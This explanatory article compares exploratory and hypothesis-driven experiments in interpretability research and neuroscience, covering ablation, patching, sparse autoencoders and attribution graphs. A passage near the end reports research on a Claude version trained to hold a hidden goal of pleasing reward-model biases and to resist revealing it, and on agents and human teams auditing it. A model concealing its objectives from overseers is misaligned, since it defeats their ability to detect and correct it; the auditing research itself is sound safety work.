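# Hypothesis-driven and data-driven experiments on neural networks

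## How experiments on artificial networks differ from experiments on brains

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Brains are also made of many connected units, called cells. Neuroscientists study which parts of the brain do what, and how the parts together produce behaviour, in animals and people. Interpretability researchers, a younger group within AI research, now ask similar questions about trained networks such as image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots.

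An interpretability researcher can run thousands of experiments on a small network in an afternoon, and often uses the results to decide what to test next. A neuroscientist may need months for one experiment, and more often designs it to test a stated hypothesis. Both fields use both methods, however, and *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes neuroscience as moving away from highly structured experiments in which the researcher controls the variables. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to the time and resources an experiment requires.

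### The basic experiments on a network

Each unit in an artificial network multiplies the output of each unit that feeds into it by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. People choose how to arrange the units, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the network does its task well. Nobody writes down the method that the network ends up using, so researchers have to investigate the trained network to find it, even though its makers can read every number in it. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that knowing the activity of thousands of units is not enough to explain how they solve a hard task.

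A network small enough to work out by hand can illustrate the main terms. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Unit A adds the two inputs. Unit B adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The network's output is A − 2B.

| Inputs | A | B | Output | Output with B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
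| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An ablation removes or silences a component to see what changes. Here the researcher holds B at 0. Three of the four answers stay correct and the fourth changes from 0 to 2, which suggests that B cancels A when both inputs are on.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose the researcher runs the network on (1, 1) but gives B the value it has on (1, 0). That value is 0, so the output again becomes 2. Patching has the same effect as ablation here only because B's value on (1, 0) is 0. In a large network the two usually give different results. An advantage of patching is that it inserts a value the component actually takes on some input.

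A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a given property from a network's activations. A probe on B could learn to tell whether both inputs are on, and so could a probe on A, since A equals 2 only when both are on. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present at some point in the network, but not that the network uses it there.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "both inputs are on". In large networks, a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of many units, rather than to a single unit. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour of the network. In the example, A, B and their connections form a circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used both terms in arguing that people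 can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) draws a roughly matching distinction between research on what a network represents and research on the operations it performs on those representations.

"Interpretability" means something different when neuroscientists use artificial networks as models of the brain. As Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) explain in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, AI researchers want to know how a network's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists need those components to correspond to something in the brain, such as a particular area or a feedback connection.

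### Hypothesis-driven and data-driven experiments

A hypothesis-driven experiment tests a claim that somebody stated before collecting the data. A data-driven experiment, also called exploratory, measures or perturbs many things without a specific claim to test, so that the results suggest hypotheses. These labels run together three questions that have separate answers:

- Where does the hypothesis come from: a theory, earlier work, or the data just collected?
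- When does the researcher fix it: before seeing the data or afterwards?
- Do the data that suggested the hypothesis also serve as the test of it?

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. A researcher might want to know which heads help the model match a verb to its subject, so that it continues "the keys" with "are" and "the key" with "is". She could ablate each head in turn on 100 sentences and find that one matters far more than the others. This experiment would be data-driven because she would form her hypothesis about that head after seeing the results.

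If she reports the effect on those same 100 sentences as her evidence, she has used one set of data both to form the claim and to test it. She could instead write down the claim and the drop in accuracy that would count as support, then ablate the head on 100 new sentences. That would be a confirmatory test, which tests a fixed hypothesis on data that wasn't used to form it. A colleague who had predicted the same head from a theory of grammar could run the same test, and the result would be equally strong evidence for both of them.

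Lindsay recommends judging the analysis methods of neuroscience by applying them to a network's activity, deriving a hypothesis about how the network works, and then designing a new experiment to test that hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, the method has produced a possible story but no accurate insight. She adds that with real brains, the best experiment for testing an insight is often infeasible.

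Both exploratory and hypothesis-driven experiments can use either recording or intervention. The 144 ablations above were exploratory interventions, and recording can test a hypothesis. For example, a neuroscientist may predict that neurons in one region will become more active before an animal makes a choice, and record there to find out. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) note in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* that researchers have typically chosen which regions to record in this way, from hypotheses based on earlier recordings and on anatomy. They also note that other researchers have sometimes silenced such regions without much effect on behaviour, so a region may become active as predicted without causing the behaviour.

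All four combinations occur in both fields, but the effort required differs most for exploratory interventions. A short loop in a program can ablate every attention head of GPT-2 small in turn. The mouse brain has over 300 identified regions, and silencing each in turn would take a long series of operations on trained animals.

### Olah's list of advantages

Chris Olah has worked on interpretability since the 2010s. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he lists the reasons he thinks his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He says he knows little about neuroscience, so his list is more reliable on networks than on brains.

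Artificial networks are easier to record from than brains. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, commonly millions. The recordings contain no noise, and the connections do not weaken with use. If researchers miss something the first time, they can return to the same units and find them unchanged.

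The weights of an artificial network are also available. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping the connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain, but Olah points out that even a complete diagram would not give the strength of each connection or show whether it excites or inhibits. An artificial network's file contains all of this, though in a form that is hard to interpret. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which contains every instruction but which people cannot readily follow.

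Olah thinks that researchers under-appreciate the effect of weight-tying, which forces many units to have the same weights. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, rely on it. A convolutional network with a unit that detects a certain curve has a copy of that unit for every position in the image, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. According to Olah, this often reduces the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. By his figures, human V1, the first visual area of the cortex, has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, have about 1,000 even on a generous definition of "early", which is few enough for people to study one at a time.

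Part of that gap comes from how the neurons are counted. The figure for V1 includes every cell, while the figure for InceptionV1 counts each set of copies once. If every copy is counted, the network's early layers have millions of units. The network still has a practical advantage, because its copies are exact. In V1, two cells that respond to the same kind of edge in different parts of the visual field each have their own connections, so a neuroscientist would have to check that they work alike.

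Another advantage is that researchers can construct the input that excites a unit most. In feature visualisation, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to increase the unit's activation. This helps with a problem Olah calls one of the thorniest in the field. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, the parting of fur, or something in the background that often accompanies dogs. Features appear in the optimised image because they raised the activation, so a complete head with eyes and ears in place suggests a head detector. Olah cautions that researchers usually constrain the optimisation to get a legible image, and that these constraints affect what they see.

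Some neuroscientists have adapted this technique by fitting an artificial network to a biological neuron's responses and optimising images to excite that network. Olah finds the work interesting but doubts that it establishes causes equally well, since an image might contain something that excites the network but does not affect the real neuron.

Artificial networks are also easy to edit. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics to switch selected neurons on or off with light, which Olah regards as a major advance. In an artificial network, a researcher can set any unit to any value or change single connections. Olah cites experiments in which Bau and colleagues removed trees or windows from an image generator's pictures by ablating neurons, and in which Hilton and colleagues stopped a game-playing program from detecting one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Cammarata and colleagues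 rewrote a large part of a network from scratch, then spliced their version into the original.

Finally, laboratories can share one identical network. Every brain has different neurons, and even the team that finds an interesting cell soon loses it, because electrodes have to come out and animals die. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of the standard InceptionV1 detects cars, and later researchers can start from thousands of such known units. Olah also counts it as a benefit that he does not have to weigh animal suffering against the value of the result, though he thinks researchers should ask whether networks might at some point deserve moral concern.

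### What carries over to language models

Olah drew most of his examples from image networks, but most of the list also holds for language models if the researcher has the weights. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the Cosyne conference in Lisbon, reports a keynote in which Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains. The neuroscientist agrees, because researchers can read all the weights, freeze and reset the model, control the conditions more tightly than with a mouse, and run orders of magnitude more tests. Editing also works on language models. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude in which researchers had turned up the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model steered every conversation back to the bridge.

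Weight-tying carries over least to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text. But in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a set of rough notes on his own site, Olah (2021) observes that a convolutional network imposes a particular structure on the interactions between neurons, whereas a transformer is more flexible and learns that structure. Even with shared weights, transformers have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one. GPT-2 small, tiny by current standards, has 36,864 distinct neurons in addition to its attention heads. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 4.7 million.

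Many neurons are also harder to interpret than the car detector because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore look for features spread over many units, for example with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This adds a step between recording and interpretation that is unnecessary when a single neuron detects only one thing.

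Optimising the input works less well for text than for images, because a program can change a pixel's brightness slightly but has to replace a word with a different one. Methods for searching over words exist, but researchers more often collect the passages from a large body of text that activate a unit or feature most strongly. These passages show what accompanies a high activation, but researchers still have to determine which part of a passage causes it.

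Different researchers can keep studying the same model if its developer has published the weights. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, for example, and get the same 144 attention heads. But if a company serves a model only over the internet, it can replace or withdraw the model, and outside researchers then lose their subject much as a neuroscientist does.

### What a recording experiment in mice costs

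The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories in Europe and the United States, has documented its work in unusual detail. Its mice learn to turn a small wheel to show whether a striped pattern has appeared on the left or the right of a screen. In the full version of the task, the pattern is more likely to appear on one side for a stretch of trials, and the mouse has to learn this from experience.

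Before researchers record from a mouse's neurons during a task, they have to prepare and train the animal, and the training alone takes weeks. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021) first operated on each mouse to attach a bar that holds the head still, let it recover and restricted its water so that a sweetened drop would serve as a reward. Of the 206 mice that started training, 140 mastered the basic task, after an average of 18.4 days (range 3 to 59). Only 98 reached proficiency in the full task, after an average of 31.5 days and about 20,500 trials.

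Meshulam and colleagues inserted Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts with hundreds of recording sites, 699 times into 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Software sorted the electrical signals into 621,733 units, but many mixed the activity of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 108 per insertion. Most recordings used two probes at once, so a typical session gave around 200 well-isolated neurons out of the roughly 70 million in a mouse brain. A session lasted 645 trials on average. Afterwards the researchers killed each mouse and imaged its brain to find where the probes had been.

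In most brain regions, more than half of the neurons responded to some aspect of the task, but the researchers could explain only a limited part of each neuron's activity. They suggest that the rest may reflect movements the task did not require, or other processes unrelated to its timing.

Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, measured how much goes wrong when ten laboratories aim at the same spot with the same equipment. They recorded 121 sessions and could use 82:

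| Reason for losing a session | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 10 |
| No usable reconstruction of the probe's position | 8 |
| Noisy channels | 10 |
| Other faults in the recording | 6 |
| Mouse completed fewer than 400 trials | 5 |

The probes entered the brain on average 356 micrometres from the planned point, in a brain about a centimetre wide, and several missed their deeper targets. Basic properties such as firing rates mostly agreed across laboratories, but some of the results that neuroscientists care about more did not. The share of neurons responding to the stimulus in one visual area differed between laboratories, as did the strength of some responses in the thalamus. By contrast, an ablation in an artificial network affects exactly the unit the researcher specifies, and a second laboratory running the same code on the same inputs gets the same numbers up to rounding.

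Few laboratories work at this scale. *Proximal CA1 20–40 Hz power dynamics reflect trial-specific information processing* (2022) reports on five animals, each of which took several months to train, implant and record from. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) reports on ten mice, which typically needed 4 to 12 weeks to become proficient. A team that can study only five or ten animals has a strong reason to decide in advance what it is looking for.

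Recording capacity is growing quickly, however. The Allen Brain Observatory's surveys cover over 63,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* contrasts them with the foundational studies of vision, in which researchers typically worked on one area at a time and tuned the stimuli by hand to suit each neuron. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded from 3,072 channels at once in trained mice, whereas each probe in Banga and colleagues' study had 384. Better probes record more neurons per animal, but the animals still need surgery and weeks of training.

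### What remains expensive for artificial networks

Experiments on an artificial network are easy to run only for researchers who have access to its weights. Developers of the most capable commercial models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can send text to such a model and read its replies, but cannot record its activations or ablate its components. They instead work on models whose weights are public, or on small ones they train themselves. Often only the developer's own staff can check whether a finding from these models also holds for a leading commercial model.

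The computing an experiment needs grows with the size of the model and, much faster, with how much the experiment tries to cover. In a mid-sized language model with 32 layers, the state at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. Saving these states for a billion word-pieces of text, at two bytes per number, takes about 260 terabytes, so in practice researchers record a sample or recompute the activations each time. The number of possible interventions also grows quickly. In GPT-2 small, ablating each head once takes 144 runs per sentence, ablating every pair takes 10,296, and ablating every set of three takes 487,344. Ablating every possible combination is infeasible. This limits what an exhaustive search can find, because ablating heads that back each other up may have little effect until a researcher ablates them together.

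Human attention is probably the scarcest resource in experiments on artificial networks. A program can record a million activations overnight, but a person still has to work out what they mean. Olah and his colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that they had spent thousands of hours tracing neurons and their connections, according to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, even though they were studying image networks, where a person can often recognise a unit's subject at a glance. At one hour per neuron, one person working full time would need about six months for the early layers of InceptionV1, about 18 years for GPT-2 small, and more than two thousand years for GPT-3.

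Neuroscientists often attribute a puzzling result to something they could not measure, such as input from a region they did not record. Researchers who study artificial networks can measure every activation and weight, so they cannot use that explanation, yet they still struggle to explain what a network does. Lindsay, a neuroscientist, concludes that recording technology was never the only obstacle in her field, and that its methods of analysis may be inadequate too.

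## The case for letting the data suggest the hypothesis

Researchers who start from data usually give one of two reasons. The first is that nobody understands the system well enough to list the plausible hypotheses in advance. The second is that experiments now take so little time and effort that researchers can run many that find nothing. The first reason applies to neuroscience as much as to interpretability research, but the second applies only where measurements and interventions are quick and easy.

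### Not knowing which hypotheses to consider

Researchers cannot design an experiment to separate two explanations until someone has thought of both. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah argues that researchers often cannot design such an experiment for a unit in a network because they do not know what functions it might perform. He imagines that neuroscientists face the same difficulty.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn regard letting the data suggest the hypothesis as normal for a young field. Physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a particular rival theory because they have good reason to think the right answer is among the few they are testing. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed the correct one, because nobody knew about nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability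 is closer to the second case, since researchers still disagree about whether "features" are the right way to describe a network. Researchers therefore first need to find out which hypotheses are worth testing.

Olah and Jermyn also distrust summary statistics at this stage. A single number can be enough to choose between two known hypotheses, but it is little help in finding a third. They describe a change to sparse autoencoder training that looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected individual features and realised the statistics were misleading.

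A pattern nobody predicted may be noise, but Olah and Jermyn argue that some patterns are too elaborate to come from chance or from the instrument. They call this the "signal of structure". When Robert Hooke saw cells under his microscope in the seventeenth century, he needed no significance test, and his observation would stand even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them. Olah and Jermyn admit that the criterion can mislead. Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network produce detailed pictures, but most of the detail comes from the original image. The criterion also applies to only some of what interpretability researchers report. The evidence that one attention head matters more than another is a difference between two numbers, which needs an ordinary statistical test.

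In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a lecture at Stanford, Batson relies more on the argument that this approach saves researchers time. He leads the work on circuits at Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs. He says that a researcher can request a graph in about 60 seconds and learn something about the model without having to "construct a whole bunch of a priori hypotheses". He adds that this takes so little effort only "once you've built the machine", and that it does not reveal everything.

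### Exploratory experiments in other sciences

In *Entering New Fields*, the philosopher of science Steinle (1997) describes this way of working in early research on electromagnetism. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a compass needle, which no accepted theory covered. André-Marie Ampère systematically varied the conditions, for example by moving the needle around the wire, to find out which ones mattered and what rules held across them. Steinle calls this exploratory experimentation. He argues that it is orderly, that it tends to occur when a field lacks reliable concepts, and that it can supply those concepts as well as new facts.

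Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, argues that wide instruments, which take many measurements at once, make exploration efficient. A biologist who can measure the activity of only one gene at a time needs a hypothesis to decide which gene to measure. With a DNA microarray, she can measure thousands of genes at once. Theory about what genes are and why their activity matters still guides the work, but she needs no hypothesis about any particular gene. By this standard, a program that records every unit of a neural network is a very wide instrument.

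Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, makes a similar argument about his own field, neuroscience. He thinks neuroscientists had good reason to start with a hypothesis when each study took a lot of work, because exploration often finds nothing of value. He expects the field to shift toward exploration now that computers can search large recordings automatically.

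Kuzovkin illustrates this with an invented example. A researcher records electrical activity from people's scalps while their eyes are open or closed, and measures its strength at 30 frequencies, from 1 to 30 cycles per second. A program finds the frequency and threshold that best separate the two conditions, splits the recordings there, and repeats the search within each group. The resulting decision tree uses only the frequencies from 9 to 12. The researcher can read from it that strong activity at those frequencies accompanies closed eyes, a hypothesis she did not have to propose herself. Kuzovkin adds that he chose to describe the data by frequency because he already knew this would make the difference easy to find. In a real study, he applied a method built from many such trees to about 11,000 recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 100 people.

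Kuzovkin wants hypothesis-driven and data-driven methods to coexist, because automatic methods can explore more complex relationships than a human modeller could. If he is right, the two approaches cover different parts of the space of hypotheses. People tend to propose explanations that follow from existing theory and are simple to state. An automatic search can also return combinations that nobody would have proposed, but only of quantities that the researcher supplied.

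The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should explore complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by looking for patterns, dividing the system into working parts, locating those parts and manipulating them systematically. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this, because a tester would first have had to think of using labels. Researchers who examined CLIP's units found some that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain. Kästner and Crook accept that such research may take much more time and labour than applying a ready-made explanation tool to a single decision.

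### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who trains a probe has to name a property first, such as "this text is in French". A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidate features that nobody specified. According to Batson, its designers borrowed a guess from neuroscience that a model probably uses only a few concepts at any moment, however many it has.

The researcher first runs the model on a large body of text and saves its activations at one point in the network. In GPT-2 small, for example, the state at each layer is a list of 768 numbers for each word-piece. Call one such list x. The autoencoder has a dictionary with many more entries than x has numbers, and each entry is a direction in the space of activations. It assigns each entry i a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive, then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training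 adjusts the directions, and the rule that assigns the strengths, to minimise

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of all the strengths fᵢ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a number λ that the researcher chooses. When λ is zero, the autoencoder can use any number of entries. Raising λ makes it use fewer entries but reconstruct the activations less accurately.

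An example with two units shows why the penalty matters. Suppose both units have an activation of 3, so that x is (3, 3), and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly from the first two directions with a strength of 3 each, or from the diagonal alone with a strength of 4.24. Training favours the diagonal because its strength is less than the other two directions' total of 6. If the two units usually rise together because of one property of the input, the diagonal is the feature the researcher hopes to find. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

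After training, the researcher labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Batson's team fitted about 30 million features to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in English or another language, when an image shows the bridge, and even when somebody describes driving from San Francisco to Marin, a trip that crosses it. A researcher might have thought to train a probe for a famous bridge, but could hardly have written down 30 million such guesses in advance.

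The choice of settings depends partly on judgement. A larger dictionary or a lower penalty reconstructs the activations better, but the results become harder to interpret when more features are active at once. Batson says his team tried a range of settings and chose one that seemed good enough. He does not claim the resulting features are the right way to divide up the network, and the penalty favours sparse descriptions whether or not the model works that way. He also found it unsatisfying that a list of features does not explain how the model recognised the bridge or what it did with that information.

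### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests one component at a time. To patch each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, a researcher runs the model once on the original sentence and once on a contrasting sentence, then 144 more times, replacing a different head each time. Attribution patching (Nanda, 2023) estimates all 144 effects together.

It uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for each small increase in an activation. Software for training networks can compute the gradient for every activation in one pass backwards through the model. The estimate for an activation is then

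(value on the contrasting input − value on the original input) × gradient.

For a component with several activations, the researcher adds up the estimates.

For example, the small network from the previous section has the output A − 2B, so the gradient for B is −2. B is 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on (1, 0). The estimated effect of patching the 0 into the run on (1, 1) is (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2. Actual patching gave the same answer.

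| Components to test in GPT-2 small | Patching each in turn | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads | 146 forward passes | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| 36,864 neurons | 36,866 forward passes | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |

These figures are for one pair of sentences. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes roughly as much as four forward passes in total. That is about 36 times less computation for the heads and over 9,000 times less for the neurons.

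The estimate can fail when the patch makes a large change, because the gradient describes only the effect of small ones. On the input (0, 0), B's sum (the inputs minus 1) is −1, so B outputs 0. Increasing the sum slightly would leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero. If the researcher replaces the −1 with 1, the value from the input (1, 1), B outputs 1 and the network's output falls from 0 to −2, but attribution patching predicts no change.

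Researchers can therefore use attribution patching as a first screen, then run activation patching on the leading candidates. The second step removes components whose effects the estimate exaggerated, but it does not recover a component like B, which never became a candidate because its estimate was wrongly zero.

### Automated circuit discovery

A list of important heads does not show how they work together. Earlier researchers traced the connections by hand, which could take months for one behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated part of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

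The researcher first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a contrasting set that does not. One test case uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 32. In the contrasting sentences, the first year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit number can follow.

Their algorithm treats the model as a diagram in which every component has a connection, or edge, to the later components that read its output. It works backwards from the output, one edge at a time, replacing the information each edge carries with the information from a contrasting sentence. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. The edges that remain are the proposed circuit.

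GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges in this diagram. For the task with years, the algorithm kept 68 of them, about 0.2%, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the circuit they had described. This is good evidence that a program can repeat some expert work on a small model, but weaker evidence that it can find an unknown circuit, because the earlier work supplied the behaviour, the contrasting sentences and the correct answer.

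The algorithm must run the model at least once for each edge it tests. Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy found that attribution patching, applied to edges, recovered known circuits better on average with a small fraction of the computation. The original algorithm is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the idea of starting with the whole model and deleting the parts a behaviour does not depend on.

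### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph combines the two kinds of method, because it traces influence between learned features instead of whole components. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The question is whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

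**The replacement model.** A transformer alternates between layers of attention heads and layers of neurons. The neurons process each position in the text separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a "cross-layer transcoder" to stand in for the neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained to minimize a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. But it uses the model's state at one layer to predict the outputs of the neurons in that layer and later ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Training it takes a lot of computing, but researchers can then use it for any prompt.

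Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original model completed correctly but without great confidence. It chose the same next word-piece as the original about half the time. To make the outputs match exactly on any single prompt, they add "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. Because the attention patterns are copied, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention heads moved it.

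Each feature that is active on the prompt becomes a node in the graph. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight that connects the two features. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The arrow between them has a strength of 2. If the other arrows into the "Texas" feature add up to 1, its total input is 3, and it becomes active if 3 is above its threshold. The calculation multiplies an activation by a gradient, much as attribution patching does. The direct influences add up exactly because the attention patterns are fixed and the transcoder has replaced the neurons, but this is true of the replacement model and not of the original.

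Around a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program prunes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. With the usual settings, the graph loses about nine-tenths of its nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers label the important features and group similar ones by hand. For example, Batson describes two Texas features that went into a group called "Texas". One is active on phrases such as "everything's bigger in Texas", and the other on text about politics and the courts.

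In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, which combines with a group for "capital" to promote "Austin". This suggests that the model takes the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that works alongside it. Batson notes that the model answers "Austin" even when asked for the capital of Dallas, a question that makes no sense but puts "capital" and "Dallas" close together. The researchers had begun with two rival explanations, and the graph suggested that both were partly right.

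The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test its predictions on the original model. They suppress a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, then record how the other groups and the answer change. They can also suppress the "Texas" features and add those for another place, which they find by building a graph for a different prompt. For California, they used the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

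| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken and "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |
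| Replace "Texas" with "Georgia" | The model answers "Atlanta" |
| Replace "Texas" with "Byzantine Empire" | The model answers "Constantinople" |

The most persuasive results come from replacing the model's representation of the state with that of another place. If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the ending of this sentence, the replacement should not make it output the new place's capital. The researchers had to add the new features more strongly when the replacement was not a US state. They think this may mean that such features fit the circuit less naturally.

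Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured these effects, so the results could have contradicted the graph. In that respect, the interventions are a confirmatory test of a claim about this one prompt. However, some of the checks could not have failed, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They describe their cases as existence proofs that a mechanism operates on the prompts they studied, and they suspect but cannot guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

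Researchers who use these graphs sometimes begin with a hypothesis. For the question about Dallas, they considered two possibilities in advance. They also expected the model to write rhyming lines without planning ahead, which the graph contradicted. But they did not have to specify which of 30 million features would take part, or design an experiment for each candidate. Their expectations gave them a reason to choose a prompt, and the graph could still reveal an answer they had not considered.

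### AI agents as experimenters

Someone still has to decide which prompt to try and what to test next, and several groups have given these decisions to AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and act on the results. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for image networks. The agent proposes what a unit detects, tests the idea by creating or editing images and reading the unit's activations, and then revises its description.

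*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an agent could investigate a whole language model. The agent investigated a version of Claude that researchers at Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this version was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked, but that researchers used interpretability methods to find features connected with the goal.

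The investigating agent could question the target and see which sparse-autoencoder features were active on a prompt. A single agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and tended to settle on an early idea and explore too little. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

People had done better on a similar task. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with this goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The comparison with the agent is rough because the teams had several days and different tools.

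The researchers could score both people and agents because they had planted the goal themselves. An agent that investigates an ordinary model can produce many plausible hypotheses, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against. The agents also tended to fix on an early idea, which weakens the hope that automation alone will lead to broad exploration. The improvement in this study came from combining many separate attempts.

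### The time it takes to read a graph

The researchers who developed attribution graphs report that much of the work is still manual. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits in a graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Even then, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Batson gives a figure of about 40% for the lower standard of seeing "some non-trivial part" of what is happening.

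A researcher could request 100 graphs in less than two hours if each request took one minute. Reading them all, at three hours each, would take her 300 hours. About 25 would give her satisfying insight, so each success would take about 12 hours of reading. She could abandon unpromising graphs early, but she would first have to recognise them.

Even a successful graph covers only part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their published cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms and are a biased sample, chosen from examples where the method had worked. The problem is worse for longer texts, and current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic expects that studying such texts will require better methods, and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results.

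## The case for stating the hypothesis first

Researchers who state a hypothesis before an experiment search more narrowly than those who start from the data, but they expect a clearer answer. A researcher who can still revise her claim can make it fit almost any result. The experiment can prove her wrong if she has fixed the claim and said which result would count against it.

### Strong inference

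In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt asked why a few fields, such as molecular biology, were advancing much faster than the rest of science. He credited a method that every scientist learns but few apply systematically:

1. List several rival hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clear result.
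4. Divide the surviving hypotheses into more detailed ones and start again.

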